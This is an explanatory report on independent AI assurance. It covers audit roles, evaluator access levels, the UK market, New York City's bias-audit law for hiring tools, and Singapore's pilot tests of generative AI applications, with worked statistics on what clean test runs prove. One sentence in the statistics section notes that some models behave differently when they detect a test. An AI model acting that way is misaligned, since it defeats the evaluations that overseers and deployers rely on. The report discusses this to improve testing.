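# Third-party AI assurance: what independent auditors can and cannot verify, and what they can learn from other sectors

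## What third-party AI assurance is and who supplies it

In third-party AI assurance, outsiders check artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the organisations that build or use them, then report their findings to someone else. Assurance covers any gathering and judging of evidence that helps another person decide how far to trust a system or an organisation. An audit is a narrower form of assurance in which the assurer compares a defined subject with stated criteria, such as a law or a technical standard, and writes a report.

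AI assurance is a young field that takes most of its vocabulary from older trades such as financial auditing and product testing. *Mind the Gap*, a paper from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), reports that governments already rely on assurance to govern AI, whether or not they plan to legislate, even though methods and the criteria for accrediting assessors are still evolving. The term also covers very different kinds of work. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group, surveys recent policy proposals and finds that they cover everything from checks on simple tools with one well-defined use to tests of complex systems with many possible uses and harms.

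### Why a buyer needs an outsider

The maker of an AI system knows what data went into it, which tests it failed and what has changed recently, while a buyer has little beyond demonstrations and marketing material. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more would narrow this gap but not close it, because some details are legitimately secret and many need an expert to interpret them. Public accounts of tests rarely give the exact conditions, and an outsider cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. This also hurts careful suppliers, because careless rivals can make the same safety claims while spending less.

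An assurer avoids the problem by examining confidential material on other people's behalf and publishing a conclusion, as financial auditors have long done. The reader then has to trust the assurer instead, and needs to know what the assurer examined.

There is some evidence that the public wants such a go-between. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), drew on focus groups with 35 members of the public. Participants cared as much about who did the checking as about how it was done, and they would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer. They had little interest in the details and looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a certification mark. The sample is small, but it suggests a risk that people who rely on a mark without reading its terms will overestimate what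 it covers.

Professional buyers have more practical motives. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 15 interviews, found that organisations hired outside assurers because they lacked skills or resources, wanted an independent test, or hoped to pay less. British police had their live facial recognition system tested for accuracy and bias by the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted a private company. One organisation in the UK intelligence community has its own experts and does nearly all such work in-house.

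### The parties to a check

Any assurance exercise involves four roles. The assurer examines an organisation's system, process or claim, and that organisation is the auditee. The reader relies on the assurer's report, and the payer funds the work. One organisation can hold two of these roles. For example, a hospital that commissions a test of a product it may buy is both reader and payer. The auditee often pays, which gives the assurer a reason to please it.

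ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the two main international standards organisations, defines the usual terms for who is checking whom. A first-party check is done by the provider of the thing being checked, and a second-party check by someone with a user's interest in it, such as a purchaser. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. Who controls the work matters more than who carries it out, so ISO/IEC still counts an internal audit by a hired consultant as a first-party check if the supplier directs it.

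ISO/IEC lists regulators that enforce consumer protection law as second parties because they stand in for users, whereas the US standards agency NIST gives government a separate, fourth role. The definition of a third party does not mention money, so a firm can take its whole fee from the auditee and still qualify, provided that the auditee does not control it. ISO/IEC treats impartiality, meaning freedom from bias or conflicts of interest, as separate from independence, and an assurer may have one without the other.

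### Four checks on one hospital tool

A hypothetical hospital is considering buying a triage tool that uses a nurse's notes and a patient's vital signs on arrival to sort patients by urgency. The supplier built the tool on a language model rented from a larger AI company, and claims that the tool misses fewer than 2% of patients who need immediate care. Four kinds of outside check are available.

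A laboratory could test the outputs. It might run 2,000 old cases through the tool, including 200 patients who turned out to need immediate care, and find that the tool misses six of the 200, a miss rate of 3%. With so few misses, the true rate for similar patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to about 6% (the 95% confidence interval), so the result neither confirms nor refutes the supplier's claim. Only a perfect score on those 200 would have put the whole range below 2%. The hospital learns roughly how this version performs on patients like those in the sample, but little about a hospital with different patients or about next month's version. The laboratory also need not say whether the tool is good enough. Testing produces information, and *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a NIST primer, explains that the formal statement that a product meets a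 requirement (an "attestation") is a separate step.

An auditor could instead check whether a supplier met a legal duty. Suppose a law obliges suppliers to measure every year whether such tools underrate the urgency of one sex or ethnic group, and to publish the figures. The auditor fixes the criteria before starting, then checks that the supplier measured as the law prescribes and published the results. A clean report lets the hospital conclude that the supplier met this duty for this period. The tool might still be inaccurate, or less accurate for one group than for another, because the law requires only measurement and publication. Carnahan and Phelps illustrate the general point with a coffee pot. A standard that covers only the electrical safety of the cord cannot give confidence in the pot, because much of the danger lies in the heating element.

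The third option is a certificate for the supplier's management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews it uses to run its AI work. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for this. The hospital can conclude from a certificate that the supplier has an organised way of finding and handling problems, which has some value over a contract of several years, but not that anyone outside the company has tried the triage tool.

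Lastly, an evaluator could review the supplier's own safety case. The supplier might argue that the tool is safe because it did well in internal tests and passes doubtful cases to a nurse. The evaluator would then read the test records, interview the engineers and look for gaps in the argument. In the standard vocabulary, verification confirms that a claim about the past is true, for example that the tests took place and produced the reported results. Validation confirms that a claim about future use is plausible, for example that the nurse will in practice catch what the tool cannot judge. Validation is much harder. In a favourable review, the evaluator tells the hospital that the evidence supports the claims, but the supplier chose which claims to make, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own criteria.

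None of the four can replace another. A hospital that could have only one would probably do best with the test, ideally run on data from its own past patients, because that comes closest to answering the hospital's question. The choice would be less clear for a tool with thousands of possible uses, because no sample of cases comes close to covering them.

### From standard to accreditation

The hospital cannot easily tell whether the laboratory or the certifier is any good. Other industries deal with this through a chain of organisations, each checking the next.

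Assurance starts with a standard, a document that experts agree by consensus and that sets out what a product or organisation must do, or how to measure it. An assurer gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit, decides whether the subject meets the standard, and issues a certificate or other attestation. Follow-up checks, known as surveillance, establish whether the subject still meets the standard. An accreditation body, which in Britain is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), checks that the assurer is competent, impartial and consistent, but does not examine the triage tool itself.

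Accreditation bodies in different countries evaluate one another against a further standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and agree to recognise one another's work, so that a buyer in one country can accept a certificate from another. Under this principle, which UKAS calls "accredited once, accepted everywhere", exporters do not need a fresh assessment in each market. Two global associations used to run these arrangements, one for laboratories and inspectors and one for certifiers. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand, replaced both.

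The chain gives people reason to trust an assurer's competence, but only as far as the standard it starts from allows. For AI, the standards are the weak part. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes technical standards for AI as still developing. At that time, UKAS was only piloting accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, and the existing certificates of individual competence in AI assurance all came from organisations it had not accredited. CISAC finds the gap widest for general-purpose systems such as large language models. Assurance of narrower applications is further along.

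The other difficulty is that AI companies update their systems constantly, whereas a water pipe stays the same after it is tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change.

### Levels of access

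An assurer's ability to find problems depends heavily on the access the auditee gives it. With black-box access, the assurer can only send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access, at the other extreme, also lets it inspect the model's internals, including the weights (the numbers that training produces) and the activations inside the network as it runs, and retrain the model for a test.

Grey-box access lies between black-box and white-box access, but writers use the term in two ways. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean access to the records of a system in use, such as logs, prompts and the actions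 the system took, without the model's weights or training data. With the triage tool, the probabilities could show that the model was almost undecided between "urgent" and "can wait" for a particular patient, which black-box testing would show only after many repeated runs. The logs would show what the tool told the nurses on a given day.

The supplier in the example rents its language model, so it probably can't give an auditor white-box access to it. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of a company building on someone else's frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) is fully credible only if somebody has also audited that model. No one party has a complete view. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that developers' internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often come across behaviour that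 never appears in controlled tests.

Besides model access, Charnock and colleagues count two further dimensions, information and time. An evaluator who knows how the developer trained the model, what safeguards it added and what its own tests showed can aim tests at likely weak points. With enough time, an evaluator can also design new tests and rerun doubtful ones. Two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in 2025, had less than a week. The paper combines model access and information into three levels. The lowest, black-box access with minimal information, might suit a minor update. The middle level, grey-box access with substantial information, is for releases with a significant jump in capability. The highest, white-box access with comprehensive information, is for cases such as a step-change in capability or a release decision that depends on the result.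 The main danger of less access is a false negative, where the evaluator misses a dangerous ability that the model has.

"Deep access" extends beyond the model to internal documents, training records, governance papers and interviews with staff. It was rare at the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators of frontier models had only black-box access. Developers have reason to be cautious, since even word probabilities can let an outsider work out a model's size and architecture. A secure enclave could help by giving evaluators a protected computing environment in which to run tests without taking the model away. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted one with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

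### Who supplies assurance, and how much of it there is

The most visible suppliers are specialist firms, most of them small. Accountants and consultants sell AI assurance alongside their older services. *Where are we now with AI assurance* (2025), published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), calls the market a considerable opportunity for the profession. Certification bodies have expanded from product and management standards into AI assurance. The British Standards Institution, for example, offers a service that tests algorithms and datasets. Non-profit evaluators such as METR and government institutes in Britain and the United States concentrate on frontier models. The government institutes' pre-release tests have found safety problems that developers then fixed.

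Experts disagree about how much of this work governments should do themselves. Brundage and colleagues favour mostly private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep pace, and that no single institution should be responsible for all oversight. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, which may influence their view. CDT is warier and warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

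Britain has the most detailed published count of AI assurance suppliers. DSIT estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in 2024, employing about 12,600 people and generating £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is the value of what firms produce minus the cost of what they buy in. ICAEW incorrectly reported this figure as revenue. The 524 firms are not all independent auditors, and they break down as follows.

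| Type of firm | Number | Share of the 524 |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms | 182 | 35% |
| Specialist AI assurance companies | 84 | 16% |
| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% |

The largest group is therefore the developers. Specialists account for £0.36 billion of the value added, but not all of that comes from independent checking, because DSIT's definition of the market includes consulting, training and software tools. The count excludes non-profits and universities because they do not sell commercial services. The UK government says that third-party firms make up a relatively small portion of the market, but does not give a share. The same roadmap also mentions an estimated 161 "UK-based assurance firms", which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 524.

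The quality of AI assurance is also uncertain. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum review which found that 38% of the AI governance tools it examined mentioned, recommended or used measures that could cause harm. No professional body sets standards for the people who do assurance work, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*, but the government plans to build a profession.

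The forecasts need even more care. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, a summary by Frontier Economics, which produced the 2024 estimate, projects £6.53 billion by 2035 if the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years. That works out at roughly 18% a year. The government's later figure of £18.8 billion by 2035 requires about 30% a year for eleven years and assumes that Britain overcomes the barriers to widespread AI adoption. The roadmap gives no method for it. The whole British cyber security sector, with more than 2,600 firms, now contributes £9.1 billion, according to the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026). The higher forecast is better read as an ambition than as a prediction, because it would require AI assurance to grow to twice the present size of this established, related industry.

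Comparable figures for other countries are scarce. DSIT reports that the British market is larger, relative to the size of the economy, than those of the United States, Germany and France, but gives no totals for the other three. Karner and colleagues cite a model that puts the global market for AI assurance technologies at $276 billion by 2030. That is more than the $184 billion that DSIT quotes as one estimate of the entire AI industry in 2024, so the $276 billion figure almost certainly does not measure the same kind of thing as the British count.

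## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City has a law much like the one imagined for the hospital's supplier. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers in the city from using certain software to screen job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has measured within the past year how the software's results differ by sex and race, and the employer has published the figures. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Academic researchers and a state auditor have since studied how the law works in practice.

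### What employers must do

The City Council passed the law in 2021 and left the details to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which also enforces it. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. It does not cover software that only transcribes or translates.

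For the law to apply, the employer must also rely on the tool's output alone, weight it more heavily than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives a tool's score 60% of the weight and an interview 40% therefore needs an audit, while one that reverses the weights does not. As Wright and colleagues point out, the law can cover one employer and not another that uses identical software.

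The employer hires the auditor. An auditor is independent if it can judge impartially, had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool, and has no job with or financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor during the audit. The definition doesn't require a licence or any particular qualification.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the results for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race the auditor did not know. The employer must also give candidates at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, if one is available, but the employer need not offer one.

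Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement, and that it gives job seekers no right to sue.

### How the auditor calculates an impact ratio

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio. To calculate it, the auditor first finds each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward, and then divides that rate by the highest group's rate.

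Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 80 of the men and 45 of the women to an interview. The selection rates are 40% for men and 30% for women, so the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.75 must publish it but can keep using the tool. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look more closely for discrimination. Local Law 144 does not adopt that rule, and one of DCWP's worked examples includes a ratio of 0.47.

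That example involves a tool that scores candidates for "culture fit". For scoring tools, the auditor finds the median score of everyone in the sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. This share, the scoring rate, replaces the selection rate. In the example, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, which gives women a ratio of 0.82.

The scoring version of the impact ratio can miss large differences between groups because it ignores how far above the median people score. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.0, which indicates parity. But the 20 highest scorers could still all be men, and an employer that considered only those 20 would interview no women.

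When a group is small, a single selection can change its ratio a lot. In another of DCWP's examples, the employer selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules therefore let an auditor leave out the ratio, which could be mostly chance, for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided that the summary explains why and still gives the group's size and rate. But in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, employers left out 20% of the ratios on these grounds, and most of the missing figures were for indigenous groups.

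### What pooled data can hide

Many employers do not handle enough applicants for a meaningful calculation, so the rules let an auditor combine records from several employers that use the same tool. Pooling can make large differences disappear, as in this invented case:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio of the less-selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.50 (women) |
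| Employer B | 10 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.29 (men) |
| Pooled | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1.00 |

Both employers could post the pooled ratio of 1.0, even though A selects women at half the rate it selects men, and B selects men at less than a third of the rate it selects women.

Pooling employers' data can also create a gap between men and women that doesn't exist at any single employer. Suppose one employer selects half of its 100 male and 20 female applicants, and another selects a tenth of its 20 male and 100 female applicants. Each employer selects men and women at the same rate, yet the pooled selection rate for women is only 0.38 times the rate for men, because most of the women applied to the employer that selects a smaller share of its applicants.

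An employer may rely on an audit that uses other employers' records only if it has given the auditor its own records or has never used the tool. An audit may use test data, meaning anything other than records of the tool in real use, only when there are too few real records for a statistically significant result. The summary must then include the reason and describe how the auditor obtained or generated the test data. An employer with three years of adequate records cannot choose test data, but it can choose to pool its records with other employers' records, which is where the problem in the table arises.

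### What a finished audit establishes

A completed audit shows that someone outside the employer and the vendor applied the city's formula to a set of records and got the published figures. Because the counts are public, any reader can redo the division.

The ratio does not show that the tool picks good employees. A tool that chose candidates by lottery would have ratios close to 1.0 for every large group and would be useless to the employer. The ratio also does not isolate the tool's effect where recruiters influence who moves forward.

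The auditor is largely responsible for finding out whether the records are complete. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on AI auditing, finds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law also does not prohibit excluding some of the historical data, such as a particular period, as long as the summary discloses the choice. In DCWP's first example, the tool assessed 250 people whose sex or race the auditor did not know, about 9% of the total, and the ratios do not show how they fared.

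An audit also cannot settle whether the hiring is lawful. A ratio above or below 0.8 does not prove whether an employer discriminated. The required calculations cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejected every applicant over 55 could still have excellent ratios. The first American settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, which Wright and colleagues date to 2023, concerned a system that automatically screened out older applicants.

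### How many employers publish

To find out how employers had responded, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to search the way a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, about four months after the law took effect, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking for an audit report and a notice to candidates on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed.

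Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report (5%) and 13 had posted a notice (3%). Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both. The students found the search slow and frustrating, and often gave up after clicking through nearly 20 pages.

The sample leans towards professional jobs, because it came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates. It also drew on a list that deliberately included employers already known to have posted audits, so the rate among ordinary employers may have been lower still. But the students may have missed some notices, because they did not apply for jobs and could not see notices sent by email.

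Outsiders cannot tell from a low publication rate how many employers broke the law. An employer that posts no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and some may well have been right.

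Published audits were still rare a year later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for all audits up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

The results that employers published look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. In a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed people in the audit industry as part of research on auditors by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Wright and colleagues report that the interviewees thought many tools on the market, if not most, would fall below 0.8. Several audit firms also had clients that paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit.

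Interviews cannot establish how common selective publication is, and the two studies share authors, so they are not fully independent. But employers have an incentive to withhold poor results. A single violation of Local Law 144 that lasted a whole year would cost at most $547,500, whereas a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much larger federal discrimination case. One employer took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups and did not respond when the researchers contacted it, though it may simply have stopped using the tool. The evidence makes selective publication likely, so the published ratios are a poor guide to how fair hiring tools are in general.

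### How the city enforced the law

For the first two years, enforcement depended mainly on complaints, and DCWP received hardly any. In testimony on a city bill, it said that it had not received a significant number and was taking an "education-first approach". In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review that found DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective.

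The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials at three city agencies, examined the department's procedures and made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a summary by a consultancy that offers bias audits, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer concerned. Because most test calls never reached the department, a shortage of complaints was very weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

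The State Comptroller's auditors also repeated one of the department's own checks. The department had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. These violations were not proven, and one company may account for several, but the gap suggests that published audits had received little official scrutiny. The department had an enforcement workbook and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it used neither properly.

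All 32 companies had published something, so this comparison doesn't cover employers that had published nothing. The department would have to search for those employers itself. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave it no power to do so, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it. The department attributed this to a lack of resources, which supports the Comptroller's reading.

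The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It maintained that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

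Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, reports that the department now has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In a speech in the autumn, Levine emphasized enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. In May 2026, council member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office within the department, with an online complaints portal. Hoodline (2026) reports that supporters see the bill as a response to gaps in enforcing Local Law 144.

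A better complaints system would keep calls from being misrouted. It would do less about null compliance, because a job seeker who finds no audit on a website still cannot tell whether there is a violation to report.

### The case for a narrow formula

The city's use of a fixed formula has advantages, especially in a field where technical standards are still developing. Every auditor has to calculate the same thing, so neither the auditor nor the employer can pick whichever definition of fairness gives the best result. The calculation follows federal guidelines that employers and their lawyers already know. Auditors also don't need access to the inside of the model, which employers often could not provide because they rent the tool from a vendor.

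Much of the work is also simple enough to automate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit company, Eticas.ai, built to streamline compliance. A broader audit might examine whether the tool predicts job performance and how it treats disabled applicants, but it would cost more and depend far more on the auditor's judgement, so two such audits would be hard to compare.

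The law may also have changed employers' behaviour in ways that the ratios do not show. Wright and colleagues, who are among its sharpest critics, think its most likely benefit is that it makes employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools, even without enforcement. Whether applicants gained is unknown, because nobody audits the human recruiters who take over, and they may be less fair than a tool with a ratio of 0.75.

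On this evidence, the law's formula measures something narrow fairly well. The more serious faults are that employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and that publishing a bad result is riskier than hiding it. Wright and colleagues propose changes that mostly address these faults. The law would cover any tool that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer says it uses the result, and employers would have to file their reports in a common format in one public place.

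They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, even a fairly arbitrary one. This would give the audit a consequence, but it would also give employers more reason to choose favourable data. With a minimum of 0.8 and the current rules on pooling, employers A and B would both pass.

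## Singapore's pilot tests of AI applications in use

In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. Outside specialists tested generative AI applications for the organisations that had deployed them. Each deployer and its tester decided what to measure, and they published their methods but not their results. New York, by contrast, prescribed one formula and made employers publish the results.

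### How the pilot worked

The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 17 applications, each from a different organisation, and 16 testing firms. About half of the 33 organisations were in Singapore. They came from about ten industries, including banking, health care and technology. Nine applications were in full use, seven were in limited release and one was still in testing. Twelve served their organisation's own staff, and five served customers or the public.

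The ground rules required an outside firm to test the application, and reviewing paperwork did not count. The tests had to cover the whole application, not just the language model inside it. A hospital chatbot, for example, combines a model with the hospital's documents, instructions and filters, and any of these can fail.

The deployers chose which risks mattered. Inaccurate or unreliable output was the most common concern (15 applications), followed by unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use (nine each). Five deployers were concerned about unfair bias and three about security.

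The AI Verify Foundation did not publish who paid for the tests. Its guide to the scheme that followed, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), mentions testers that had already worked for free, so at least some probably charged nothing in the pilot. The guide also presents the scheme to testers as a way to meet potential customers. A tester that hopes to win a deployer's business has much the same reason to please the deployer as one that charges a fee.

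Participants volunteered, and an organisation that expected an embarrassing result had little reason to join, so the 17 applications are a poor guide to generative AI in general. According to the foundation's project page, *Global AI Assurance Pilot*, participants expressed interest in February and tested in March and April, and the foundation presented the lessons in May. The organisers did not ask for the test results or measure whether the applications later harmed anyone. The pilot is therefore good evidence of how outsiders can test an application, but not of whether testing made the applications safer.

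### Checking a hospital's summaries

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital, built an application that reads colonoscopy and tissue reports, extracts the main facts and recommends when the patient should have another examination. SoftServe, a digital consultancy, tested it. The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) puts the work at about 30 hours for both sides.

They started with the risk that a patient would come back too late because a summary had missed a polyp or departed from medical guidelines. The hospital also had doubts about the off-the-shelf metric it had been using to score summaries, and wanted a score that reliably reflected expert judgement.

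The question "Is this a good summary?" is hard to answer consistently, so SoftServe replaced it with two questions that have right and wrong answers. The first was whether the application correctly extracted eight key facts, such as the number of polyps and the size of the largest. The second was whether its recommendation matched the one an expert would give under the American guidelines the hospital uses.

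For test cases, the hospital supplied about 100 past reports without patients' identities, and its staff worked with medical experts to write the correct answers. The hospital also changed the application's instructions slightly so that the application listed the facts in a fixed format. This made the answers easy to compare, but SoftServe was then testing a different version from the original.

SoftServe then wrote scripts that compared the application's facts and recommendations with the experts' answers. It also turned the medical guidelines into code to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts the application had extracted. Other checks looked for contradictions, such as a summary that gives a size for the largest adenoma (a polyp that can become cancerous) when the report mentions none.

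The scoring system's code did not cover some unusual cases. SoftServe also did not carry out a planned check of the experts' answers against the guidelines, so an error in the answer key could have gone unnoticed.

The accuracy figures are confidential, but the hospital and SoftServe did report that the application sometimes made the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. A test of the recommendations alone would have missed these errors. A wrong fact can still lead to the right recommendation because the guidelines may call for the same follow-up for several reasons. If a patient needs an early examination both because one polyp is large and because there are many of them, the application can miscount the polyps and still get the date right. The same mistake might lead to the wrong date for a patient whose polyps are all small.

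### Scoring a bank's emails with another model

The accounting and consulting firm PwC tested an application at Standard Chartered Bank that drafts emails to wealthy clients. The application combines each client's details with the bank's investment views, and a relationship manager reviews each draft. Scoring was harder because an email has no single correct version.

According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025), PwC turned the bank's standing instructions to the model into a checklist. One item concerned wording that promises the client something. PwC scored each draft by the percentage of items it met. It also looked for statements that contradicted the client's data or had no basis in it, and measured how similar the drafts were when the application wrote to the same client several times.

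These measures can miss errors. Several drafts can be nearly identical and all wrong, and a checklist drawn from the bank's instructions cannot reveal that the bank forgot an important instruction.

The bank supplied 20 invented client profiles with two drafts for each, and the two firms created more, including unusual cases. A second language model graded the drafts, a method called "LLM-as-a-judge". Human experts graded some drafts on the same measures so that PwC could compare the grades, but the firms did not publish how often the experts and the model agreed. The firms' contracts and internal risk reviews took considerable time before the work could start. The work took about 620 hours, roughly 20 times as long as the hospital's.

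Testers in the pilot often used AI models to grade applications' outputs. The AI Verify Foundation gives the number of applications graded this way as 13 in one place and 14 in another. Human grading is slow and expensive, but model grading needs to be checked. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines that drew on the pilot, warns that model judges can give longer answers higher grades and can grade the same answer differently on different runs. It recommends that human experts check a sample.

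A high rate of agreement between the judge model and the experts can be misleading when failures are rare. If 2% of drafts broke the bank's rules, a judge that approved every draft would agree with the experts 98% of the time and catch none of the failures. A better check is to give the judge drafts that experts have already rejected and count how many it also rejects.

### What 300 clean tests prove

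Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred test cases. Suppose that an application passes 300 tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes one test is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

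The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and the approximation works well when p is small. With 300 tests and no failures, the bound is 1%. An application that fails once in 100 uses would pass all 300 tests about one time in 20, and it would fail 10,000 times in a million uses.

| Tests with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
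|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 60,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. This is enough to find common faults, but even 200 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 1.5%. At Changi General Hospital, a perfect score on 100 reports would still have been compatible with an error rate of 3%.

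The pilot's organisers published a figure that overstates what testing can detect. In a guest essay in the main report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing company Guardrails AI wrote that about 10,000 prompts would catch a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence, and IMDA repeated this in its guidelines. At that failure rate, 10,000 prompts have only about a 63% chance of catching at least one failure. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts.

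The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests are independent and representative of real use, that the application stays the same, and that the scorer catches every failure. If a model judge catches only half of the failures, the bound for 300 tests with no recorded failures doubles from 1% to 2%.

Prompts written in advance often violate these assumptions. Testers can include only the problems they think of, while real users misspell words, paste in strange documents and change the subject halfway through a conversation. Many testers also used language models to produce prompts in bulk. If 300 prompts are rewordings of ten questions, and the application handles all versions of a question alike, they amount to ten tests, for which the bound is about 26%. Developers may also adjust the application until it passes a familiar set of prompts, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

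The 3/n estimate can also be too high. Red teamers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, using prompts much nastier than those in ordinary use, so an application that withstands thousands of them may fail ordinary users less often. But the tests still cannot give a failure rate for those users. A random sample of real queries would come closest, but the pilot's testers could not use live data, and some applications do not keep detailed enough records.

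Deployers don't always require every response to be safe. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, so an application could give 80 unsafe responses and still pass. Its developers accept this because few users will attempt sophisticated attacks, but they call for an investigation of even a single failure on high-stakes topics. IMDA lets each organisation set its own pass mark, and advises doing so before testing to avoid adjusting it to fit the results.

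### Which tests carried over

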